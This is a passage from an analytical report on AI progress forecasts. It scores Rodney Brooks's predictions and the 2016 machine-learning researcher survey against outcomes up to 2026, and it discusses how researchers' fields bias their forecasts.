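The conversational agent is the only language ability on the list, and Brooks was too hard on himself in assessing this prediction. In January 2024 he judged half of it to have come true. People could now talk to ChatGPT aloud, and it didn't fall into recognisable patterns, but it couldn't remember anything beyond the current conversation. Two years later he concluded that he had been too optimistic about 2025. He said language models would need some form of memory for past events, and probably continual updating, before an agent could talk as if it understood people's lives and emotions.

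That is more than Brooks asked for in 2018. His prediction requires an agent to keep long-term context, but doesn't specify how or mention emotions. OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let the chatbot draw on a user's earlier conversations. The feature looks up stored information without retraining the model. It can miss things, but it does carry context from one conversation to another, so going by the wording of his prediction, Brooks was right that such a system would be in use in 2025.

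His laboratory date may even have been too late. In July 2021 Facebook released BlenderBot 2, a research chatbot that saved information from one conversation and used it in later ones. But it was much worse at conversation than ChatGPT and may not have met the requirement to avoid repeated patterns, so it doesn't clearly disprove his prediction of no earlier than 2023.

Brooks's prediction of a "next big thing" "beyond deep learning" is a less convincing success. In January 2022 he set aside two or three candidates because they all came out of deep learning. A year later, after ChatGPT's release, he thought the answer might be systems that combine neural networks with symbols. He didn't choose language models until January 2024. They are deep neural networks, so they shouldn't count by the standard he applied in 2022.

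Brooks defends the prediction as one about a change of fashion. In the comments on the 2018 post, a reader named Yann objected that the general idea of deep learning was "simply not going away". Brooks agreed, but said he meant that the hype around it would burst and something else would become the new "poster child" for AI. Language models did become that. But on this reading he was predicting what people would talk about, so it isn't a capability forecast. If he meant a different technology, the prediction hasn't come true and has a year left.

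The prediction about the press is also about opinion. Brooks marked it as met in January 2021, citing an article in The Economist about AI's limitations, which is not quite the same as declaring the era of deep learning over. A better example was MIT Technology Review's January 2019 analysis of 16,625 research papers, which suggested that the era was coming to an end. Such stories did appear by 2020, as Brooks predicted, but they were wrong, since deep learning produced GPT-3 that year and ChatGPT in 2022.

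Brooks misjudged large language models when they arrived. In January 2021 he called GPT-3 an overhyped stupidity and said its ramblings would keep it out of "any serious product". Eighteen months later GitHub began selling a coding assistant based on a descendant of GPT-3. In January 2023 he told readers excited by ChatGPT to calm down, and predicted that large language models "may find a niche" but that their novelty would wear off. By January 2026 he was praising the rapid progress of coding assistants, although he still regarded them as a narrow success. He made these judgements after the 2010s, so they don't count towards his score, but they show that his caution was much less justified for language models than for robots.

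The 2018 post contains a broader forecast that has fared badly for the same reason. Brooks expected "point solutions", each built for one job, "for a long, long time to come". Most working robots still fit that description, but a single language model can now translate, write programs and pass exams in many subjects. Brooks gave no date for this forecast, so this report gives no verdict on it.

### His predictions for humanoid robots

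In March 2025 Brooks made five new predictions for 2026 to 2035, which he republished the next month in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. In one, he forecasts that robot dexterity will be "pathetic" and that, unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical system, walking humanoids will be too unsafe to work close to people.

The dexterity forecast will be hard to score because Brooks didn't say how good a robot hand would have to be to prove him wrong. He said in January 2026 that dexterity could improve markedly over the decade and still be pathetic. His low opinion of the companies involved makes this a bigger problem. In the same scorecard, he wrote that their robots had not demonstrated any practical work, although one of Figure's models had already done months of factory work.

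The safety prediction is easier to test than the dexterity one, because injury records from homes and workplaces would support or contradict it. For dexterity, Brooks could adopt Holson's harder chores and state how many a robot on general sale would have to do by the end of 2035.

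## Machine-learning researchers' 2016 forecasts, scored ten years later

Unlike Brooks, the machine-learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues attached probabilities to their dates. The questionnaire covered both language and physical tasks, and the ten-year forecasts ran to May and June 2026. The researchers expected machines to master both kinds of task at about the same time, but machines could answer questions and write essays well before they could fold clothes at a shop worker's speed.

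### What the survey asked

Grace and colleagues invited 1,634 authors from the NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 replied. Each respondent saw four of the 32 narrow tasks, chosen at random, so only 24 to 52 people forecast any one task.

As with the questions about high-level machine intelligence, some respondents were asked for the probability that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, and others for the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

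Under the definition that AI Impacts published, a task was feasible if a leading, well-funded laboratory could get a machine to do it in less than a year, whether or not the lab wanted to try. Some verdicts are therefore a matter of opinion, because a task can count as feasible even if no lab has done it. The definition also gives labs an extra year, so a success in late 2026 can show that a task was feasible that summer, and a robot that first manages a task in early 2027 could still overturn a verdict that it wasn't feasible in time.

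### The score in early 2023

Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts six and a half years after the survey. No ten-year forecast was due yet, so he used the answers that gave the number of years until a task reached a given probability. He took the median answers for each task and rounded the probability down. If they were a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he treated the forecast for early 2023 as 10%. He counted a task as feasible only if a lab had publicly done it.

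By his count, respondents had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible, and ten were. Their Brier score was 0.21, better than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every task a 50% chance. Their score would have worsened to 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner, and to 0.27 if they had expected each to take 1.5 times as long. The overall pace of their forecasts was therefore about right.

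The respondents were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once and got a worse score, 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that respondents knew which areas would move fastest. But the average score over all possible shuffles of his figures is about 0.27, so respondents' knowledge of particular tasks helped them roughly half as much as his comparison suggests. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 tasks would succeed, and gave each a 31% chance, would have scored 0.21, the same as the respondents.

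Most of the error came from six tasks that AI could do by then, although respondents had given each only about a 10% chance. These included answering open-ended questions, writing simple Python programs and transcribing speech in a noisy room. Levermore concluded that text generation and coding had progressed faster than forecast, while games and robotics had progressed more slowly. Respondents had been especially confident about Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers with a catapult. They gave a program a 90% chance of beating the best players within six years, but none had.

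That example also shows how hard it can be to judge whether a task was "feasible". Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecasting AI Progress* that university groups with modest computing power had won the Angry Birds contest in most years. A large company might have succeeded if it had tried. Judges also disagree about tasks that companies did attempt. Zhang and colleagues counted the Atari task as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the standard set of games. In 2023, Levermore counted it as not achieved.

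### Language tasks by 2026

Six of the tasks test language understanding fairly directly. Levermore judged that three of them, all kinds of question answering, were already feasible in 2023:

- answering factual questions that are easy to look up, such as which poison oleander contains
- answering open-ended questions, such as why the lights dim when a microwave starts
- giving good answers to questions with no settled answer, such as whether the thylacine is extinct.

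The first two verdicts were generous, because the survey required a program to do better than an expert with internet access, and the chatbots of early 2023 often invented facts. The verdicts are much better supported in 2026, because models can now search the web and compare several pages before answering, which the survey allowed. Some leading models still guess when relying on memory, but that matters less for questions they can look up.

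Levermore judged that AI could not yet write the school essay, which had to earn high marks in a high-school history class and pass plagiarism detectors. Two weeks after he published his scores, OpenAI released GPT-4, which earned the top grade on an American history exam that includes essays and lets high-school students earn college credit. By 2026 Gemini could score about 80% on the University of Tokyo's world history paper, which is harder than most school essays. Plagiarism detectors look for copied text, so a newly written essay should pass. It might be flagged by software that looks for signs of AI writing, but the survey didn't mention such software.

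The translation milestone required AI to translate about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled as a translator. It covered most kinds of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Levermore judged in 2023 that it had not been met. The models of 2026 very probably meet this standard, which is well below a professional's. That assessment of the 2026 models is based on their general command of these languages, not on a direct comparison with untrained bilinguals.

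Phone banking is the doubtful case. A program had to match human operators at serving callers, including with many one-off requests, and annoy customers no more than people would. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an AI voice system for callers and then decided to cut 45 jobs, but reversed that decision in August 2025. The reversal is evidence against one bank's system in 2025, but it doesn't show what the best laboratory could have built a year later, so it is fairest to score this task both ways.

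### Running, folding and building by 2026

The running task required a two-legged robot that could beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). All six took more than two and a half hours, and most of the robots in the race depended on remote control, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

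On 19 April 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Honor won the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, steering itself. The human record was 57 minutes and 20 seconds, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). The robot averaged 11 minutes and 57 seconds per 5 km. Joshua Cheptegei's 2020 world record for 5,000 metres, set on a track, was about 12 minutes and 35 seconds.

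A robot that can keep up this pace for 21 km can clearly keep it up for five, so the task was feasible, although a very strict judge could reject the result because the robot did not run a separate 5 km race against the fastest people. The robot showed this two weeks before the first ten-year forecasts fell due. Robots soon became faster over short distances too. In August one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, as reported in ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026).

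Robots did less well at the two tasks that need hands. One was to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee. Gobano's robot folded towels at 68% of a worker's pace in late 2026, but a shop employee also has to fold shirts, trousers and jumpers. The other was to assemble any LEGO set from its instructions with general-purpose hardware. General-purpose robots had shown only far simpler assembly work by then. Neither task counts as met, although the extra year in the definition leaves some room for doubt, especially about laundry.

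### Two mathematics tasks

Respondents gave two mathematics tasks a median 5% chance of being achieved within ten years. One was to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a notoriously hard contest for university students in North America. Of the 27 people who gave a ten-year probability for it, three-quarters said 10% or less. Those who answered in years put a 50% chance 35 years away. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student had scored 90.

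The other task was to come up with theorems good enough for top mathematics journals and prove them, "routinely and autonomously". Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening within 50 years. OpenAI's AI refuted a central conjecture in computer science four months after the ten-year mark, within the year that the definition allows, and more results of that standard followed in November. These results show that AI can prove such theorems. There is less evidence that it can come up with them, since the best-known results answered questions that people had already asked. On balance the task counts as met, but a strict judge could disagree.

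### The ten-year scores

The table sets the median ten-year probabilities, as published by AI Impacts, against these outcomes. The averages in the last column are Brier scores.

| Task | Chance within ten years | Feasible by mid-2026? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Phone banking | 40% | Unclear, scored as yes | 0.36 |
| Simple factual questions | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
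| Open-ended factual questions | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| School history essay | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| **Language average** | **42.5%** | | **0.34** |
| Folding laundry | 55% | No | 0.30 |
| Assembling any LEGO set | 57.5% | No | 0.33 |
| 5 km race | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| **Physical average** | **47.5%** | | **0.37** |
| Putnam competition | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |
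| Publishable theorems | 5% | Yes, with some doubt | 0.90 |
| **Mathematics average** | **5%** | | **0.90** |

For the essay, the calculation is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56. For laundry it is (0.55 − 0)² = 0.30.

All three scores are worse than 0.25, so respondents would have done better by always saying 50%. Respondents were too pessimistic about most of the language tasks and both of the mathematics tasks. Of the three physical tasks, they thought running was the least likely to be feasible, but it was the only one that succeeded.

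Some of the scores depend on the doubtful verdicts. If phone banking wasn't feasible, the language score improves to 0.31. If AI can't yet choose its own theorems, the mathematics score improves to 0.45 but is still poor. The half-marathon verdict matters most, because rejecting the race as evidence would give the physical forecasts a score of 0.24, making them better than the language forecasts instead of slightly worse. The scores are therefore too uncertain to show which of these two groups of forecasts was more accurate overall.

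The result for manipulation is firmer because it doesn't depend on the race. Respondents gave the two manipulation tasks an average chance of 56%, compared with 42.5% for the six language tasks. At least five of the language tasks became feasible, but neither manipulation task did.

Even so, the gap between 42.5% and 56% doesn't show that respondents firmly expected machines to master laundry before translation. Each figure is the median of 16 answers. In the tables that Zhang and colleagues reproduce from the 2016 data, the middle half of the answers runs from 27% to 90% for laundry and from 27% to 71% for translation. Different people answered for each task, and changing a few answers could have reversed the order.

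### The same forecasts in the other wording

The answers given in years came from different respondents, so they provide a check. Levermore's rounding method converts them into ten-year probabilities. Half of the people asked about laundry expected the chance to reach 90% within ten years, so their forecast for 2026 becomes 90%. For translation, respondents gave a 50% chance at seven years and 90% at 15, so that forecast becomes 50%.

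| Tasks | Average chance, asked for a probability | Brier score | Average chance, asked for years | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six language tasks | 42.5% | 0.34 | 63% | 0.17 |
| Three physical tasks | 47.5% | 0.37 | 63% | 0.44 |

People who answered in years were more optimistic about both language and physical tasks. This made them much more accurate about language, where progress was fast, and less accurate about physical tasks, where it was slow. They gave the two kinds of task the same average chance, so they were no better at predicting which would come first. Their laundry forecast has a squared gap of 0.81, one of the largest in the survey.

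Grace and colleagues also combined the two wordings into one forecast for each task. These forecasts put the 50% point an average of 8.8 years away for the language tasks and 8.6 years away for the physical ones. Like the answers to each wording, they support the conclusion that machine-learning researchers in 2016 did not foresee how much faster AI would progress in language than in manipulation.

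### How later surveys moved the dates

In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked authors from the same two conferences about 18 of the same tasks, some slightly reworded. They asked when a task would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible, which is a harder standard. An earlier forecast than in 2016 therefore means that opinion had shifted, but a later one might only reflect the new wording. Thirteen of the 18 forecasts moved earlier, including those for the Putnam competition, by 29 years, and publishable theorems, by 12.

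Those figures combine both versions of the question. The table shows the median year for a 50% chance among people who answered in years.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2023 | 2024 |
| Phone banking | 2022 | 2027 |
| Folding laundry | 2021 | 2029 |
| Assembling any LEGO set | 2026 | 2028 |
| Putnam competition | 2051 | 2032 |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2039 |

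Forecasts for mathematics moved a long way in the right direction, but not far enough. In the other version of the question, the median estimate of the chance of matching the best Putnam entrants within ten years rose from 5% to 50%. The dates for laundry and LEGO moved later, even though the 2019 LEGO question allowed specialised hardware, which should have made the task easier. Only 13 to 26 people answered in years for each task, and statistical tests of whether the two surveys differed gave conflicting results.

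Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. Among those who answered in years, task forecasts had moved later, not earlier. Part of the apparent shift between the surveys may therefore come from new people entering the sample rather than from people changing their minds.

In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about all 32 tasks again. They compared 18 of them with the 2016 results, and the forecast dates for 15 had moved later. The method makes later dates hard to avoid, even if respondents had not grown more pessimistic, because the later surveys kept tasks that machines had already mastered and respondents could only answer with a number of years from now. A program beat top professionals at poker in 2019, for example, yet respondents in 2023 still gave the poker task a future date.

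The change between 2022 and 2023 is more informative because only 14 months separated the surveys and ChatGPT came out in between. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for the other 11. Among people who answered in years, the expected wait for good answers to questions with no settled answer fell by five years, and for open-ended questions by just over two. The wait for laundry fell by less than a year and the wait for LEGO rose slightly, but the wait for running fell by about three and a half years.

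The expected wait for AI to prove publishable theorems barely changed. In October 2023, respondents still expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove such theorems or solve a famous open problem. Researchers had revised their forecasts in response to the abilities ChatGPT displayed, but few expected its successors to become good at research mathematics within three years.

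### Whether the answers can be split by research area

The 2016 sample is the closest thing to a mid-decade survey of deep-learning researchers, but it also included others. NIPS and ICML accept work on statistics, theory and other kinds of machine learning, and some of the highly cited respondents worked in theoretical computer science or neuroscience. Respondents had spent less time in the field than people who didn't reply, an average of 8.6 years compared with 11.1, and had fewer citations.

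The questionnaire could have helped to separate them, because it asked some respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest. AI Impacts used the answers to estimate how fast each person's own area was progressing, but did not publish the task forecasts by area. The groups would be too small anyway. Of the 16 people who gave a ten-year probability for laundry, perhaps no more than two worked on robots.

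The 2023 survey is large enough for such a comparison, with about 250 forecasts for each task, and it repeated the question about research area. Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised data. If the data still include research areas, somebody could check whether robotics researchers gave later dates for laundry than language researchers did. The result would show how the two groups differed after ChatGPT, but not what they had expected in 2016.

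## How a researcher's field can bias a forecast

A roboticist who has spent ten years watching grippers drop objects will probably expect slower progress than a computer-vision researcher who has spent those years watching error rates fall. A field prior is an expectation like this, which a person brings from their discipline before looking at the particular question. The table lists the main forecasts from the seven cases and the forecasters' fields.

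| Case | Forecasters | Ability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys by field | AI, robotics and AGI researchers | Nearly all human work | Not yet due |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Symbolic-AI researchers | Commonsense reasoning | No date given; neural networks scored 90% in 2019 |
| Exam projects | Allen Institute, mixed AI | Answering science questions | No date given; success within four years of the failed contest |
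| Exam projects | Todai Robot team, logic and language research | Passing the Tokyo exam | Later than forecast, by at least three years |
| Dispute over language | Hinton, deep learning | Following a video's story | Later, by about four years |
| Dispute over language | Marcus, cognitive science | Fluent reading and reasoning | Not yet due; reading is ahead of his dates |
| Robot manipulation | Roboticists | Warehouse picking | "Near future"; robots took on more of the work over the next decade |
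| Brooks's list | Brooks, robotics | Physical help and delivery in homes | No robot clearly beat his earliest dates |
| Brooks's list | Brooks, robotics | Conversation that keeps context | About on time |
| 2016 survey | Machine-learning researchers | Language tasks | Mostly earlier |
| 2016 survey | Machine-learning researchers | Laundry and LEGO | Later |
| 2016 survey | Machine-learning researchers | Mathematics | Decades earlier |

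Forecasts were sometimes too early and sometimes too late, even within one group. Machine-learning researchers expected laundry-folding robots too soon and success in competition mathematics far too late, so general optimism or pessimism doesn't fully explain their errors. Five more specific explanations describe how a field might shape a forecast, and each fits some of these cases better than others.

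### Optimists choose the field

According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, a forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on unrelated things, such as optimism. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, its researchers will tend to forecast early dates even when their knowledge is sound. This tendency should be strongest among AGI researchers, because they have chosen both AI and its most ambitious goal.

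The surveys support this, since AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. The gap is about two decades in AI Impacts' collection of forecasts. AI Impacts thinks this is the most that selection could account for, because AGI researchers might also know something that others don't. The bias can also affect averages, because AGI researchers made 13 of the 41 public statements since 2000 that AI Impacts counted, although they were a small part of the field.

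Other cases don't fit this explanation. Selection should have made machine-learning researchers too optimistic about language, which their own methods were improving, but they were mostly too pessimistic. The members of the public in Walsh's survey had not chosen careers in AI, yet they expected human-level machines to arrive more than 20 years earlier than the specialists did. But they had chosen to read an article about a poker-playing program, so perhaps they were unusually enthusiastic too.

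People may also choose a problem because it is hard. If some symbolic researchers chose to work on common sense for that reason, they would have expected slow progress before they started.

AI Impacts concluded that experts probably underestimate the time until human-level AI, perhaps by decades. Nobody can check that yet, but adding years to the 2016 forecasts for language and mathematics would have made them less accurate.

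### Specialists know how their own problem has failed

Researchers who know a problem's obstacles from experience may think it harder than outsiders do. They may also underestimate neighbouring problems, whose obstacles they know less well. They would then forecast late dates for advances in their own field and early dates for advances in others.

Robin Hanson's question about progress within a person's own subfield helps test the first half of this. Hanson worked in AI from 1985 to 1993. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks people are consistently overconfident when they estimate abstract, faraway things. He instead asked about the past. He also wanted people to judge each field as researchers had defined it 20 years earlier, because it is easy in hindsight to pick out areas that happened to do well.

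Most of the estimates of progress that Robin Hanson published on Overcoming Bias were low, as we would expect from this explanation. In 2012 Melanie Mitchell said that analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way to human ability in 20 years. Murray Shanahan's estimate was 10% for knowledge representation, a central subject of symbolic AI. Neither had noticed any acceleration.

At the pace implied by Mitchell's 5%, the remaining 95% would take another 380 years. Within about a decade, language models could solve many of the letter puzzles that researchers had long used to study analogy, though they were less reliable on unfamiliar versions. The specialists may have been right to be cautious about past progress, but its pace was a poor guide to later progress.

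Specialists in the same subject could also disagree widely. Boi Faltings worked on constraint satisfaction, which means finding a solution that meets a set of conditions, such as a timetable without clashes. He said programs had passed human ability at this 20 years earlier. Francesca Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said her field had come 10% of the way and was slowing down. In robotics, Jeff Legault's estimate of 5% was at least five times Aaron Dollar's estimate for grasping.

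In the 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers answered a similar question and reported how long they had worked in their area. AI Impacts turned their answers into dates by assuming steady progress.

| Time in the area | Answers | Median wait for human-level ability, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

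Recent acceleration could explain why more experienced people seem far more cautious. Suppose a field makes almost no progress for 15 years and then gets 10% of the way to its goal in five. A newcomer who saw only the last five years would accurately report 10% in five years, which implies another 45 years to reach the goal. Someone who had been there throughout would report, just as accurately, 10% in 20 years, which implies another 180.

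Two-thirds of the respondents said that progress in their area was speeding up. Seniority also made no detectable difference to the dates respondents gave when asked directly about human-level machines. So the table is weak evidence that years of failure make people pessimistic about the future.

Hanson asked people only about their own subfields, so his survey can't show whether they judged other subfields carelessly. The 2016 survey offers a hint that researchers may underestimate the difficulty of work outside their field. According to AI Impacts, respondents who answered in years put a 50% chance of automating a truck driver's work 10 years away, a surgeon's 30 years away and an AI researcher's 50 years away. They expected their own job to last longest, though that ordering may turn out to be right, and nobody asked surgeons to rank the same jobs for comparison. The respondents' optimism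 about laundry also fits, since few of them worked on robots.

### Roboticists were not always cautious

Some of the roboticists closest to self-driving cars were not cautious about them, which suggests that repeated failure had not made roboticists cautious in general. Chris Urmson, a roboticist from Carnegie Mellon University, led Google's self-driving car project. In a TED talk in March 2015, he said that his elder son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one.

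That set a target of about September 2019. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Teenagers almost everywhere still needed a licence to travel alone by car. By March 2016, Urmson was more cautious and told an audience in Austin that the wait might be three years or 30, depending on the place.

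Karl Iagnemma and Emilio Frazzoli, roboticists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded the company nuTonomy. In 2016 it planned to offer self-driving taxis commercially in Singapore by 2018, but it missed that date. The date was a company target as well as a forecast, so it doesn't show exactly what the founders believed. Still, their expertise in robotics didn't keep them from publicly committing to a date that was much too early.

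Recent progress in driverless vehicles helps to explain the confidence. In 2004 DARPA held a desert race for them, and none got as far as eight miles. Five finished a similar race the next year, and in 2007 six completed a course that included traffic and junctions. Researchers who had seen such rapid progress, which had no equivalent in work on robot hands, had reason to expect more, much as deep-learning researchers did after object recognition improved in 2012.

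Researchers seem to expect their field's recent results to continue, which makes them cautious after a run of failures and confident after a run of successes.

Even so, roboticists drew different lessons from the same cars. Brooks gave later dates than the industry because he paid more attention to how long deployment takes. He argues that getting something to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers. He described a Waymo ride that left him somewhere other than his house, even after he spent more than 20 minutes with customer support.

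### Forecasting a method instead of an ability

A researcher who is asked when machines will understand language may instead estimate when their own method will achieve it. If so, the forecast is likely to be too late whenever a rival method succeeds first.

This fits the symbolic researchers and the exam projects best. The designers of the Winograd challenge were thinking about how to supply explicit knowledge, and Arai was thinking about the shortage of old exam papers. Both were real obstacles for methods that became unnecessary once language models could learn from ordinary text.

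Brooks avoided this mistake in his prediction about conversation. He described what an agent would do without saying how it would work, so his dates could be roughly right even though he hadn't foreseen language models.

Manipulation is also consistent with this explanation. No new method made robot hands suddenly capable in the 2010s, so roboticists who based their forecasts on their existing methods did not face that kind of surprise.

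Machine-learning researchers' forecasts are harder to explain by their field. In 2016 they were too pessimistic about most language tasks, even though a neural network later succeeded at them. Perhaps they were picturing the networks of 2016 rather than the transformer, which came later. But anyone can fail to foresee an invention, so this explanation has little to do with their field.

Confusion between method and ability does not easily explain Hinton's error either. He forecast progress by the method he had helped create, and that method eventually succeeded, but his forecast for video was still about four years too early. Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant link between the approaches people favoured and the dates they forecast for human-level machines. The confusion therefore explains particular mistakes better than differences between whole groups.

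### The test can contain the field's theory

Researchers who design a test of an ability have to decide what that ability consists of. If they are wrong, a machine may pass sooner than they expect, and they may then conclude that the test didn't measure the ability.

That is close to what happened with the Winograd challenge. After language models had succeeded at it, two of its three designers judged it inadequate. Their change of mind was reasonable, but it left no agreed answer on whether the models had common sense.

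The exam projects show that researchers can misjudge a test their field didn't write. School and university examiners wrote the questions for students, with no theory of AI in mind. The theory came from researchers such as Etzioni, who argued that a program would need common sense to interpret the science questions.

Physical tests leave less room for this bias. Whether a robot moves a rubber duck to a container doesn't depend on what anyone believes about intelligence. A laboratory can still choose a flattering test, as OpenAI arguably did by having a robot hand solve a Rubik's cube while ordinary software worked out the moves. People can also argue about the wording of a forecast, as Brooks did when he excluded four-legged robots that climb stairs. But roboticists have argued less about whether success at picking or folding counts as manipulation.

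People outside the field also underestimate how quickly AI systems will learn to pass tests. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 questions about AI from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

The results may mean that AI improves at well-defined tests faster than it affects the wider world, though Prieto doubts that the other measures were good enough to show this. For instance, one tracked supercomputers used mostly for scientific simulations, and shortages had pushed up the price of graphics chips. The result on benchmarks is firmer. The forecasters had not designed the benchmarks, so a field's attachment to its own theory can't be the whole reason they underestimated progress on them.

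### Forecasters have something to gain

A public forecast can attract investors, recruits or readers. People who sell a technology are therefore likely to predict it too early, and people known for criticising it are likely to predict it too late. Both groups would probably make more moderate forecasts in private, or when rewarded for accuracy.

Most of the missed self-driving car forecasts that Brooks collected came from company executives. Urmson and the founders of nuTonomy also had products to develop. This may explain why they sounded so different from the roboticists who surveyed contestants after Amazon's picking contest and warned that substantial scientific progress was still needed.

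In Müller and Bostrom's anonymous survey, the median date for human-level machines was 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers and 2040 among AGI researchers. In AI Impacts' collection of public statements, the corresponding dates were 2051 for AI researchers outside AGI and 2033 for AGI researchers. The forecasts used different definitions and were made in different years, so this is at most a hint that AGI researchers gave earlier dates in public than they did anonymously.

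Rewarding accuracy doesn't remove the errors either. The Metaculus tournament offered prize money, and its forecasters still underestimated progress on benchmarks. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected laundry-folding robots too early, though they had nothing obvious to gain from predicting them.

More recent forecasts show that people with a stake in the outcome can also be right. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI and careers, compared 18 months of progress with what different groups had expected. He found that company leaders were mostly just slightly too optimistic, while AI experts were too pessimistic. He suggests that reading a leader's promise of six months as six to 18 months would have worked well.

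Todd argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so this conclusion partly vindicates him. His rule also has exceptions. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in December 2024 Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Still, one can correctly infer from leaders' financial interests which way they would err, but not that their forecasts would be worse than other people's.

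Critics also have reputations to protect. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to foresee AI's advances in mathematics. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Concern for his reputation may have influenced Marcus, but he could also have reached that view from his long-standing arguments about neural networks, and it is hard to tell which.

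### Specialists and trained generalists

If working in a field distorts people's forecasts about it, skilled outsiders should be able to forecast more accurately. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this in 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks. Superforecasters are generalists with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. Participants worked in teams for four months, explained their reasoning and could earn rewards for accuracy. They stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out.

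The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
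| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The specialists forecast all four results better than the superforecasters did, but both groups did poorly. If each result is treated as a yes-or-no event, the specialists' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Four results are too few to measure anyone's general forecasting skill, especially since all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

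Across the 38 questions on all subjects that had known answers, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On two climate technologies, the specialists' greater optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The specialists were also further from the true cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity.

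Specialists expected more progress than generalists did in both AI and climate technology, which supports the idea that people who are optimistic about a technology choose to work on it. Their optimism made their forecasts more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. If so, their better AI forecasts may partly reflect luck in which field they had chosen. But they may also have known more about AI, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

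The tournament had too few forecasts from AI specialists to compare roboticists, symbolic researchers and deep-learning researchers. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that only nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI and only five answered another question about AGI. The median date was 2046 for the nine specialists and 2060 for the superforecasters.

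A larger study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in June 2025 and asks the same people for new forecasts every month. Its 339 experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between these groups' forecasts were small and rarely statistically significant.

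The panel's organisers compared each pair of expert groups on every question that clearly concerned the speed of AI progress, which gave 408 comparisons. They found 32 significant differences, or 7.8%. If the groups held the same views, chance would produce about 20, so 32 is slightly high, but the comparisons overlap because they involve the same people. There was no sign that economists were consistently sceptical or that people in industry were consistently enthusiastic.

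Individual experts disagreed far more. Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that, in the wider debate, people with similar training who work together and study the same data often reach very different conclusions.

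Most of the panel's early forecasts that can now be checked were too cautious. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Todd reports that the score had reached 94% by September 2026, and that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem that month. The median expert had put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 60%.

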